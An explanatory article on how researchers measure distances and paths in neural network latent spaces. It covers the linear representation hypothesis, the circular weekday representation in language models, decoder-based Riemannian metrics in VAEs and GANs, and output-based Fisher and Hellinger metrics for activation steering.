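# Measuring distances and paths in the latent spaces of neural networks as a tool for interpretability

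## What distance and path mean inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and outputs a new list for the next layer. Researchers call these numbers activations. A list of n numbers specifies a point in n-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, so each input gives a point at each layer. Latent space is the space of all the vectors (lists of numbers) that a network computes internally. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer. "Activation space" means the latent space at one layer and token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, activation space has 4,096 dimensions.

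Interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers represent and how the network uses them. A single one of the 4,096 rarely represents anything a person could name, so researchers study how whole points lie relative to one another. Distances between points could show which inputs the network treats as alike, and paths could show what lies between two internal states. Paths matter in practice for steering, which means changing a network's activations while it runs to change its output. Someone moving a model from "Monday" to "Thursday" in small steps has to choose the states in between, and would like those states to be meaningful. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), a set of posts from an interpretability company, makes the ambitious claim that activations form curved shapes that mirror the structure of the world, and that people can use those shapes to understand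 and control AI systems.

A trained network represents inputs as points, but it doesn't come with a measure of the distance between them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe the meaning of distance in representation space as an open question. Most work uses a default measure without settling that question.

### Straight lines, and the hypothesis behind them

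The default measure is the Euclidean distance between activations a and b, written ‖a − b‖, which is the square root of the summed squared differences of their coordinates. The other common measure, cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For vectors of length 1, each measure determines the other, because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

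The default path between points a and b is the straight line (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1. Linear steering moves activations along such a line, usually by adding a multiple of one fixed vector. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that this amounts to assuming activation space is flat, and that the usual reason for assuming so is the linear representation hypothesis.

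The best-known form of the linear representation hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea predates the name, and in 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same direction separated male words from female ones. If a concept has a single direction, and position along it gives the concept's strength, then a straight line is the obvious path, because moving along it adds or removes that concept and leaves the rest alone.

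How well the linear representation hypothesis holds up depends a good deal on what one tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of the king-and-queen type but fell below 30% on a larger analogy benchmark. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is close to irrefutable because a failure for one feature in one model doesn't rule out success for other features or models, and a success also shows very little about them. Yet the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 447 new papers in 2025, up from 2 in 2022, and Lee and colleagues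 found that a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, without testing it in the case at hand.

### Seven days on a circle

One of the counterexamples is a good test case for what follows. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that a model's state is a sum of a few such representations out of a very large stock. To look for violations of the first claim, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time to see what shapes they formed. In GPT-2 and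 Mistral 7B, the group for days of the week formed a ring with the days in calendar order, and the group for months formed another ring.

A day's position on the ring also affects the models' answers, at least at the seven points where the days sit. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Without any intervention, Mistral got 31 of 49 day problems right and Llama got 29. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α numbers the days. Then they overwrote that point with the point for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day.

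Whether a circle refutes "linear" representation depends partly on what "linear" means. The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, but one direction is not enough to represent it.

In an idealised version, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The distance between two of them can be measured along the circle (the arc) or straight through it (the chord).

| Days apart | Arc | Chord | Cosine similarity |
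|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 | −0.90 |

The choice between arc and chord hardly matters for neighbouring days. For days three apart, the arc is three times as long as a single step, matching the calendar, while the chord is only 2.25 times as long. The larger difference is in where the two routes go. The arc from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the chord lies 0.22 from the centre of the circle, and its distance from the days ranges from 0.81 for Tuesday and Wednesday to 1.22 for Saturday. Pushing a model's activation to that midpoint therefore puts the model in a state that doesn't resemble any particular day.

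Real activations are less regular than this. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B, where even spacing would give 51.4°. Modell and colleagues looked at the weekday ring of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that it also moves up and down along the third, so it looks like a neat circle partly because a two-dimensional view hides that movement.

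The arc is a curve that researchers draw through seven measured points. Engels and colleagues noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours, though phrases like "very early on Monday" did pull the point a little towards Sunday. When Gupta and colleagues repeated this with clock times, the pull was at most 6.3°, and phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. They conclude that the ring behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous dial. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the ideal arc, the nearest day is still 0.45 away. That is closer than 0.81, but as far as anyone has found, the model's activations do not naturally fall there.

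### The vocabulary of curved spaces

Researchers use terms from differential geometry to define "measure along the circle" precisely and to extend the idea to shapes that nobody can draw. *Differential geometry for generative modeling* (Hauberg, 2025) gives an accessible account of most of these terms.

A manifold is a set of points that looks like flat space near each of its points. The Earth's surface is the standard example, since a small enough patch of it is nearly a plane. The weekday circle is also a manifold, because a short enough piece of it is nearly a straight segment. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, however it bends and even if the space around it has 4,096 dimensions.

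A chart is a coordinate system for part of a manifold, like one page of a road atlas, and an atlas is a set of charts that covers the whole manifold. For the weekday circle, a natural coordinate is u, the time in days since Monday. This works until Sunday meets Monday again, so a circle needs at least two charts. Charts can distort distances. Gauss proved in 1827 that no flat map of any part of a sphere can preserve all distances, and Hauberg applies the same lesson to machine learning, where flattening a curved set of data distorts it. Measuring true lengths therefore requires information beyond the chart's coordinates.

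Suppose a smooth map f takes coordinates to points in another space, as the chart's inverse takes u to a point on the circle. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. It converts a small step in the input into the resulting step in the output, and it can vary from point to point. For the ideal circle, f(u) = (cos 2πu/7, sin 2πu/7), so J is the column (2π/7)(−sin 2πu/7, cos 2πu/7). This vector points along the circle and has length 2π/7, or 0.90, everywhere, so each day corresponds to a distance of 0.90 along the circle.

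A Riemannian metric assigns to each point z a symmetric matrix G(z) with positive eigenvalues, which varies smoothly with z. A small step v from z has length √(vᵀG(z)v). When G is the identity matrix everywhere, this is ordinary Euclidean length. Otherwise, a step's length can depend on where it starts and which direction it goes, much as the time it takes to walk an inch on a map depends on the terrain and, on a hillside, on the direction. In two dimensions, steps of equal length from z form an ellipse, where Euclidean geometry would give a circle.

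With a price for every small step, a whole path gets a length. Cut the path into short pieces, price each piece where it lies and add up. As the pieces shrink, the sum becomes an integral. For a path z(t) with t from 0 to 1 and velocity ż,

L = ∫₀¹ √( żᵀ G(z) ż ) dt.

Walking the same route faster or slower leaves L unchanged.

A geodesic is a locally shortest path, meaning that small changes cannot make it shorter, like a string pulled tight over a globe. Several geodesics can join the same two points, and the distance between the points is the length of the shortest path overall. On the weekday circle, the path forwards from Monday to Thursday is a geodesic of length 2.69. The path backwards through the weekend has length 3.59, and it is also a geodesic because no small change that stays on the circle can shorten it.

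A common way to get a metric is to use a pullback metric, which defines the length of a small step v as the distance it moves the output of a map f. If the output space is Euclidean, that distance is ‖Jv‖, where J is the Jacobian of f, so the metric's matrix is G = JᵀJ.

On the circle, with coordinate u, this gives G = (2π/7)² ≈ 0.81, whose square root is the 0.90 per day from before, and three days give 2.69. This is the length of the arc, as expected, but only because u is the only coordinate and no value of u corresponds to a point inside the circle. If the path can use the whole plane with the identity metric, the shortest route is the chord again. To make the arc shortest, the metric has to give more weight to distance through the interior. Suppose it multiplies length by 1 on the circle and by c everywhere else (an abrupt jump, which a proper smooth metric would have to blur). The chord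 from Monday to Thursday then has length 1.95c, and the arc is shorter once c exceeds 2.69/1.95, or about 1.38. Below that value, the metric implies that the model "should" go straight through the middle, even though the points have not moved.

### Choosing a ruler

The linear representation hypothesis does not determine how to measure distance in a latent space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, examine its common formulations and find that none of them requires a notion of length or angle. The formulations require only addition, scaling and straightness, which any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves, even one that stretches some axes and squashes others. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosine similarity, and uniform rescaling changes distances. According to Yao and colleagues, cosines and norms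 appear in the evidence that people offer for the hypothesis. The hypothesis itself gives some reason to prefer straight paths, but no reason to prefer Euclidean distance.

The network's outputs do not supply it either, at least at the final layer. There the model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for the context with a vector for the token, coordinate by coordinate, and summing. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that applying an invertible matrix to all the token vectors, and its inverse transpose to all the context vectors, leaves every output probability unchanged. Suppose the context vectors form the ideal weekday circle, with Monday at the right-hand end of the horizontal axis. The distances from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday are both 0.87. Stretching the circle horizontally by a factor of ten changes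 them to 3.85 and 8.46, yet the model's outputs stay the same as long as the token vectors are shrunk by the same factor along that axis.

The extent of this freedom depends on the part of the network. Yao and colleagues show that it holds for the "query" and "key" vectors that a model compares when it decides which earlier tokens to draw on, but that the same change of coordinates leaves the main vector that runs from layer to layer untouched. Euclidean distance can still be useful, as the GloVe analogies show when they work, but a researcher who reports it has chosen one metric among several. Wurgaft and colleagues describe three for activation space: the flat metric, one that lengthens paths through regions where activations are rare, and one that measures a path by how much the model's output distribution changes along it. In their experiments, steering along the weekday curve gave more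 orderly outputs than steering along the chord.

A metric can be well defined but uninformative. Modell and colleagues give the best argument that distances along a curve are meaningful. They treat a concept as a set of values with its own distance between them, such as the number of years between two dates or the angle between two hues on the colour wheel. They assume that if two nearby values are a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their representations is g(d²), where g is a decreasing function. For unit vectors a and b, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2g(d²), which is about −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Small steps in activation space are therefore proportional to the corresponding steps in the concept, and adding them up makes path lengths proportional too. This holds however cosine similarity behaves between distant values, because the assumption only covers nearby ones.

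Their tests went fairly well. For calendar dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distance along the curve tracked distance in the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence from colours was weaker. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, distance measured in plain years did not fit, and the correlation reached 0.99 only after they used a logarithmic scale that stretches the recent years. This may well be a discovery about GPT-2, but it also means that the test depends on someone guessing the right distance for the concept, and that they can try another if the first doesn't fit.

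The weekday example shows how hard it can be to tell whether measuring distance along a curve is useful. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between days in Llama 3.1 8B with distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities. Distances along the activation curve correlated with those output distances at 0.99, and straight-line distances at 0.89. The gap was wider for months, at 0.89 against 0.53. The curve did better both times, but any two loops that visit the same seven days in the same order, with roughly even gaps, will have arc lengths that agree closely, whatever else is true of the model. On the ideal circle, the chords in the table above already correlate with the arcs at 0.99 and rank every pair of days in the same order. In that case, a researcher who only wanted to know which days the model treats as similar could have used straight-line distances or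 read the output probabilities.

Neither the linear representation hypothesis nor the network's outputs determine which metric to use, so a researcher has to choose one with any method of this kind. The researcher also has to check whether the resulting distances and paths reveal anything about the model that a simpler measurement would have missed.

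## Distances measured through a decoder

The oldest way of choosing a metric comes from work on generative models, which produce new data, such as images, from latent vectors. The model's decoder is a function f that turns a latent point z into a data point f(z). Data points, unlike latent points, often have an established distance, such as the Euclidean distance between two images' pixel values. A researcher can therefore decode a latent path and measure its length in data space. This is equivalent to measuring the path in latent space with the pullback metric G = JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of f.

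Most of this work uses one of two kinds of model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs the decoder with an encoder, which compresses each data point into a latent code. Training improves the decoder's reconstructions of the data and pushes the codes towards a single round Gaussian cloud. A generative adversarial network (GAN) needs no encoder. Its decoder, called the generator, turns random latent vectors into images. The training signal comes from a second network, which classifies images as real or generated.

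The Gaussian cloud makes Euclidean distance between codes misleading. Chen, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2018) that because the cloud has no gaps, kinds of data that are far apart in data space can end up side by side in latent space, with the decoder's output changing abruptly at the border. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg give an example in *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) with handwritten zeros and ones, where a code is closer to a code for the other digit, just across the border, than to another code for its own digit.

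### A line that decodes to a curve

The decoder f(z) = (z, z²) has one latent dimension and two data dimensions. The latent points 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart. They decode to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are √2 ≈ 1.414 apart in a straight line, but that line runs through points such as (0.5, 0.5) that the decoder cannot produce. To measure along the curve, take the Jacobian J, which is the column (1, 2z). Then G = JᵀJ = 1 + 4z², and the length is

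∫₀¹ √(1 + 4z²) dz = √5/2 + ¼ ln(2 + √5) ≈ 1.479.

A small step in z moves the decoder's output 2.24 times as far at z = 1 as at z = 0. The decoded curve has length 0.574 from z = 0 to z = 0.5 and 0.905 from z = 0.5 to z = 1, so its midpoint is at z ≈ 0.61. With one latent dimension, there is only one route from 0 to 1, and the metric can change only the route's length and where its midpoint falls.

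With two latent dimensions, the shortest route can change too. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) uses a saddle-shaped surface whose height above the point (z₁, z₂) is z₁² − z₂². The points (−3, −3) and (3, −3) are both at height 0. The route that is straight in the (z₁, z₂) plane drops 9 units by its midpoint and climbs back, so its length on the surface is 19.5. A detour through (0, 0) is longer in the plane but stays at height 0, so its length on the surface is only 8.5. Shao and colleagues trained a VAE on 50,000 points from the saddle. On the approximate surface that its decoder produced, the shortest path they found between the two points was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line.

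### Empty regions look cheap to cross

For each data coordinate, a VAE's decoder outputs a mean μ(z), which is the reconstruction, and a standard deviation σ(z), which estimates how far real data may lie from it. In early work, according to *Geometry-Aware Hamiltonian Variational Auto-Encoder* (2020), Chen and colleagues and Shao and colleagues used only the mean, through the plain metric JᵀJ, while Arvanitidis and colleagues also took σ(z) into account.

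Distances computed from the decoder mean μ alone are unreliable where there are no data, because training constrains μ only near the codes of real data points. In a gap between these codes, μ could stay nearly constant. Its Jacobian would then be close to zero, and so would the measured length of a path across the gap.

A decoder that blends smoothly across the gap has a similar problem. Suppose a black image has one white pixel, of value 1, that must move ten places to the right. Each one-place move turns one pixel off and another on, a distance of √2, so the path through ten moves has length 14.1. Fading the pixel out in its old position while fading it in at the new one gives a path of length only 1.41, even though every image along the way has two grey pixels and resembles nothing in the data.

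Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with 15,000 small images of a pendulum at random angles. The angle is circular, so the images form a closed loop. When they measured length using the decoder's mean, the straight line through latent space was shorter than the path along the data. They fixed this by smoothing the metric, replacing each singular value s of G with s³/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, a value of 10 becomes 9.9 but a value of 0.1 becomes 0.001, so directions that already added little length now add almost none. With a large λ, the average length over 100 pairs of images was 0.353 along the data, 0.820 along the straight line and 0.319 along the shortest path they found. Lengths along the data also rose in proportion to the angle between the two pendulums. But they needed a large λ to get the path they knew to be right, which is little help for data where the right path isn't known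 in advance.

### Adding the decoder's uncertainty

Arvanitidis and colleagues addressed the same problem by including σ. In a VAE, a decoded data point is

x = μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε,

where ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each data coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Keep ε fixed while z moves, and write N for the diagonal matrix with ε on its diagonal. The Jacobian of x is then Jμ + N Jσ, where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation, and

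JᵀJ = JμᵀJμ + JμᵀN Jσ + JσᵀN Jμ + JσᵀN²Jσ.

This metric is random because N is. Averaged over ε, the two middle terms vanish, since each entry of N has mean 0, and N² becomes the identity, since each squared entry has mean 1. The expected metric is therefore

E[G] = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ.

An ordinary decoder that output μ(z) and σ(z) as one long list would have exactly the same pullback metric.

The second term measures how fast σ changes, though it is often described as a penalty on uncertain regions. A plateau of large, constant σ would add length to a path only where the path gets onto the plateau and off again. If σ for one pixel rises from 0.1 to 2.1 along a path and falls back, the path's length is at least 4. If all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image do so together, it is at least 4 × √784 = 112. The metric keeps shortest paths near the data only if σ grows as a path leaves the data.

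Ordinary networks don't reliably provide this. Training fits σ only where there are data, and Arvanitidis and colleagues found that elsewhere it was sometimes high and sometimes low. In an informal look at public VAE code, they also found that many programmers fix σ at 1, which makes Jσ zero and removes the second term.

Their remedy was a radial-basis network, which computes the inverse variance for each data coordinate as a sum of bumps:

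1/σ²(z) = Σₖ wₖ exp(−λₖ‖z − cₖ‖²) + ζ.

The weights wₖ are positive, ζ is a tiny positive constant that prevents division by zero, and the centres cₖ come from clustering the codes of the training data. Far from every centre the bumps shrink towards zero, so the inverse variance falls and σ rises. With a single bump, w = λ = 1 and negligible ζ, σ is 1 at the centre, 1.65 at a distance of 1 and 7.4 at a distance of 2. σ therefore rises steeply around the data, then levels off at 1/√ζ far away. On handwritten zeros and ones, the new σ also improved the VAE as a model of the data, raising the average log-likelihood of unseen images from −68.25 to −50.34.

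The wall is partly a design decision, though. Its position depends on where the training codes lie, and the researchers set its steepness with a parameter. The resulting distances reflect the distribution of the data as well as how the decoder maps latent points. *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2020) states that the method's success depends on meaningful uncertainty estimates. An ordinary GAN has no σ from which to obtain them.

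Uncertainty can also come from an ensemble of decoders trained from different random initial weights, which tend to agree where the data constrain them and disagree elsewhere. Averaging JᵀJ over the members gives the metric of the average decoder plus a term that grows with the spread of the members' Jacobians around their mean. If two decoders have slopes of 1 and −1 across a gap in the data, their average is flat, so the crossing has zero length under the average decoder's metric. The average squared slope is 1, so the crossing has a positive length under the ensemble metric. This method doesn't require designing a barrier to keep paths out of empty regions, but it does require training several decoders, which are not guaranteed to disagree in every such region.

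### Average metric or average length

When the decoder is random, the length of a path is random too, and its average differs from the length under the expected metric. Suppose half the decoders in an ensemble stretch a certain small step to length 2 and the other half shrink it to 0. The average length is 1, but the expected metric gives the square root of the average squared length, which is √((4 + 0)/2) ≈ 1.41.

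Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry*, study the alternative of averaging lengths directly. They define the length of a small step v as

‖v‖_F = E[√(vᵀGv)],

whereas the expected metric gives √(vᵀE[G]v). In general no matrix G(z) reproduces ‖v‖_F for every direction v, so it isn't a Riemannian metric. It belongs to Finsler geometry, which allows more general rules for the length of a small step. Steps of equal length from a point no longer have to form an ellipse, and can form other rounded convex shapes.

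The squares of the two lengths differ by exactly the variance of the random length, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the example above. The expected metric therefore includes a penalty for uncertainty that the Finsler version leaves out. The Finsler version is better for measuring the average length, but the expected metric, though a cruder average, may be better for finding paths that stay near the data.

In practice the choice rarely matters for high-dimensional data. Pouplin and colleagues cite a bound of C/(8D) on the relative gap between the two path lengths, where D is the number of data dimensions and C is a constant. They conclude that the expected Riemannian metric is a good approximation. If each coordinate independently follows the stretch-or-vanish example, the gap is 29% for D = 1 but about 0.016% for the 784 pixels of a small image. Pouplin and colleagues' own proofs cover Gaussian processes,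 which are probability distributions over whole functions, and do not apply directly to VAEs. A VAE's noise is independent from one data point to the next, so its decoder is not a smooth random function. Arvanitidis and colleagues avoid this problem by holding ε fixed along the path, which is more a convenient modelling choice than a fact about VAEs.

### Tests on digits, movements and proteins

Arvanitidis and colleagues tested whether clustering by these distances recovers known categories. They made three sets of images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each set contained three digits, with 1,000 images of each. They trained a VAE on each set, divided the set into ten parts and ran k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k centres, with either Euclidean distance or the expected metric. The F-measure below would be 100% if the groups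 matched the digits perfectly.

| Digits | Euclidean distance | Expected metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

These improvements are large, but the baseline is weak, because VAE training packs all the codes into one round cloud and leaves little cluster structure for k-means to find with Euclidean distance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the decoder's mean from that of the wall around the data, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain a method using only the codes' positions would have achieved. The wall clearly mattered in another of the paper's experiments, where random walks under the expected metric stayed among the data while Euclidean ones drifted away.

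Chen and colleagues compared decoded straight lines with shorter paths on several kinds of data. The length fell from 74.3 to 62.9 for a pair of digits, from 2.89 to 2.57 for a pair of poses from a person walking, and from 1.48 to 0.54 for a simulated robot arm. A search for short paths should find shorter ones, so the lower lengths alone aren't evidence that the new paths are better. The decoded outputs are more informative. The straight line between the two digits crossed the regions of four digit classes, while the shorter path crossed only two. For the walker, the straight line produced large jumps in posture with little movement between them, while the shorter path produced a smooth, natural walk.

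In *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Michelis and Becker (2021) compared straight lines with shorter paths throughout a latent space. They trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on four of the MNIST digits. From each of 1,000 random points, they took a step of fixed size in the direction that changed the image fastest, then searched for a shorter path to the same endpoint. The paths they found were on average 10.2% shorter than the straight lines. They treat this figure as a worst case because they chose the direction to make straight lines look bad, though their search may also have missed the shortest paths. The figure varied a lot across the latent space, so they warn against judging a generative model by a few smooth-looking interpolations.

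Proteins let researchers test these distances against something other than appearance. In *What is a meaningful representation of protein sequences?* (2020), published in 2022 as *Learning meaningful representations of protein sequences*, Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma report that taking the geometry into account significantly improves interpretability and reveals biological information that otherwise stays hidden. In Pouplin and colleagues' summary of the result, shortest paths in a latent space of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics, follow the branches of the family's evolutionary tree. This is better evidence of meaning than a smooth series of digits, because the tree describes a real history that the decoder was not trained to reproduce. It isn't fully independent, since biologists also infer such trees by comparing sequences.

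### Are learned image spaces nearly flat?

Shao and colleagues found a large difference between straight and shortest paths on the saddle, but not on photographs. They trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity faces, and on about 530,000 images of house-number digits. The shortest paths were only a little shorter than decoded straight lines and looked much the same. Measuring distance along them grouped similar images hardly any better. The score for how tightly images with the same label cluster (higher is better) was 0.778 with shortest-path distance and 0.764 with straight-line distance for faces, and 0.9025 and 0.9021 for house numbers.

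Shao and colleagues concluded that the surfaces their decoders produced have very little curvature. In the technical sense used here, a rolled-up sheet of paper is flat because rolling it changes no distance within the sheet, and the curve (z, z²) is flat for the same reason. Even on a flat surface, straight lines in the latent coordinates may not be the shortest paths. On an ordinary plane with polar coordinates, for example, a straight line drawn in radius and angle usually corresponds to a spiral. The direct comparison of path lengths is therefore more relevant evidence than the low curvature.

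That comparison used a metric based on the decoder's mean, with no variance term, so it could easily have missed a gap in the data that looked short to cross. The search represented each path with about ten points and started from the straight line, where it might have got stuck. Shao and colleagues also cautioned that they had tested only one type of network on two sets of images.

In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) reach a related conclusion for much larger GANs. They computed the metric at hundreds of random latent points in each model, along with its eigenvectors, ordered by how fast the image changes along them. They then used the metric at one point to measure how fast the image changes along another point's eigenvectors, and correlated these rates with the first point's own eigenvalues. For BigGAN, which generates images of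 everyday objects and animals, the correlation averaged 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. The metric was much the same everywhere, at least in which directions change the image a lot and which barely change it.

On an ordinary scale the correlation for BigGAN was only 0.66. This scale gives more weight to the fastest directions, which contribute most to the length of a typical path, so it's arguably the better guide to that length. Wang and Ponce also warn that their statistic partly reflects how unequal the directions are, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Michelis and Becker found less uniformity in their two-dimensional VAE, where the fastest direction changed from place to place.

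If a metric were constant, with the same matrix H at every point, every straight line in latent space would be a shortest path. The length of the line from a to b would be √((a − b)ᵀH(a − b)), which is very different from Euclidean distance when H weights directions unequally. In BigGAN, 10 of the 256 eigenvectors accounted for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, so two codes could be far apart along the other 246 and still decode to nearly identical images. The near-flatness results therefore mostly weaken the argument for curved paths in these models. Euclidean distance is still worth replacing, though one fixed matrix might provide most of the improvement.

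Differences in dimension may explain some of the disagreement. A two-dimensional VAE has to fit several digit classes into a plane, with sharp borders between them. *Feature-Based Interpolation and Geodesics in the Latent Spaces of Generative Models* (2019) argues that in high-dimensional latent spaces, a straight line between random points is close to the best path by a measure of realism, provided the decoder's derivative doesn't vary too much along it. But when the endpoints were chosen so that the line passed near the centre of the latent space, the straight line produced poor-quality faces, which an optimised path avoided.

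These experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and don't settle the matter for current models, because diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have since displaced GANs for most image generation. Pouplin and colleagues list robot motion, the control of a quadrotor drone and the generation of video-game levels as practical uses of the expected metric. Jacobians of a deep network take a lot of computation, so for a new model it makes sense to measure how much shorter the best available path is than a straight line before committing to them.

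### Pixel distance is not meaning

A decoder metric depends on the distance used in data space, and pixel distance is a crude measure of how much two images differ in content. Moving the white pixel ten places in a single jump changes the image by √2, the same as moving it one place. Shifting a photograph slightly can change more pixel values than replacing a face with a similar one.

The usual response is to add another map after the decoder. Suppose h turns an image into a list of features, such as the activations of an image-recognition network. The metric becomes JᵀMJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian and M is the pullback metric of h on image space. Wang and Ponce used features that track human judgements of similarity. When they recomputed the metric with pixel distance in three GANs, its entries correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with those of the feature-based version. For small steps in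 these models, the generator apparently shapes the metric far more than the choice of image distance does. The choice of distance mattered more in a GAN trained on piano recordings. There, metrics based on raw waveforms and on spectrograms, which show how much of each pitch is present over time, correlated at only 0.53.

A map that discards more information can also change the path. Michelis and Becker fed the decoded digits into a classifier and measured distance by its output probabilities. Distances were then short within a class and long between classes, so the resulting path passed through fewer digits than the path based on pixels. Both paths are correct for their own metric, and which is more useful depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the picture or the classification changes.

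A distance that matches human perception can identify changes people notice, but those changes are not necessarily easier to describe than others. Wang and Ponce showed 185 people images from four GANs, altered along different latent directions. Only 48.5% of participants saw changes along the slowest directions, while 93.5% saw changes along the fastest, even though the steps along the fastest were 5 to 10 times smaller. Many of the noticeable changes had obvious descriptions, such as a turn of the head. But participants rated changes along the fastest directions about as hard to describe as changes along random directions at right angles to them (4.91 and 4.82 on a nine-point scale, a difference well within chance).

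Applying the method to a language model requires a different map, because no decoder turns an activation in the middle of the network back into the text that produced it. The rest of the network can serve as the map instead. It turns the activation into probabilities for the next token, much as Michelis and Becker's classifier turned images into probabilities for digits.

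## Distances measured by the change in a network's output

Activations matter because of the outputs they lead to. A natural rule is therefore that two activations are far apart if the model answers differently when it continues from each of them. Let F be the part of the network that runs from the chosen layer to a probability distribution over possible answers, such as the days of the week. Wurgaft and colleagues define the corresponding metric on activation space as

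G_F(h) = J_F(h)ᵀ g J_F(h) + εI,

where h is an activation, J_F is the Jacobian of F, g is a metric on probability distributions, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The first term is a pullback metric like the decoder metric, with answers in place of images. The second adds a little length to every step. F also depends on the prompt, because the later layers draw on the activations of other tokens, so the same two activations can be close together in one sentence and far apart in another.

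In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) call this the principled metric for steering. They argue that Euclidean distance gives equal weight to all 4,096 directions in Llama's activation space, even though most of them barely affect behaviour, while a metric based on outputs ignores changes that don't affect the answer. An output-based metric also handles the stretched weekday circle, because the stretching changed Euclidean distances but left the model's outputs, and therefore the first term of G_F, unchanged.

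A simpler method is to run the model from each activation and compare the two outputs directly. The pullback distance can be larger, because it counts every change in output along the path between the activations. For example, the function f(x) = x² has the same output at −1 and 1, but any path between them takes the output from 1 down to 0 and back, so the pullback distance is 2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there is often a path that avoids these extra changes. The distance then adds little to a direct comparison of outputs, though the metric still provides a path between the activations.

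### Why square roots put distributions on a sphere

The usual choice for g is the Fisher metric. If a small step changes the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ by dp₁, …, dpₙ, its squared length is

Σᵢ (dpᵢ)² / pᵢ.

Dividing by pᵢ gives a change in a small probability more weight than the same change in a large one. This fits the common view that going from 0.1% to 1.1% is a bigger change than going from 50% to 51%. For small steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is approximately half the squared distance given by the Fisher metric.

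Taking square roots of the probabilities simplifies the formula. Let sᵢ = √pᵢ. Then dsᵢ = dpᵢ/(2√pᵢ), and the squared Fisher length becomes 4 Σᵢ (dsᵢ)², which is four times the ordinary squared length of the step in s. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the squares of the sᵢ also sum to 1, so every distribution lies on a sphere of radius 1 centered at the origin. No sᵢ is negative, so the distributions cover only part of the sphere. With three possible answers, they cover an eighth of an ordinary sphere.

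The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2 so that it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common:

d_H(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.

With two possible answers, shifting 0.01 of probability from one to the other gives a Hellinger distance of 0.007 between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.49), but 0.052 between (0.001, 0.999) and (0.011, 0.989). For small steps, Hellinger and Fisher lengths differ only by a constant factor, so they have the same geodesics. These are arcs of great circles, like the shortest routes between cities on a globe. The Hellinger distance is the straight chord between the two ends of an arc, and adding up small Hellinger steps along the arc gives the arc's length.

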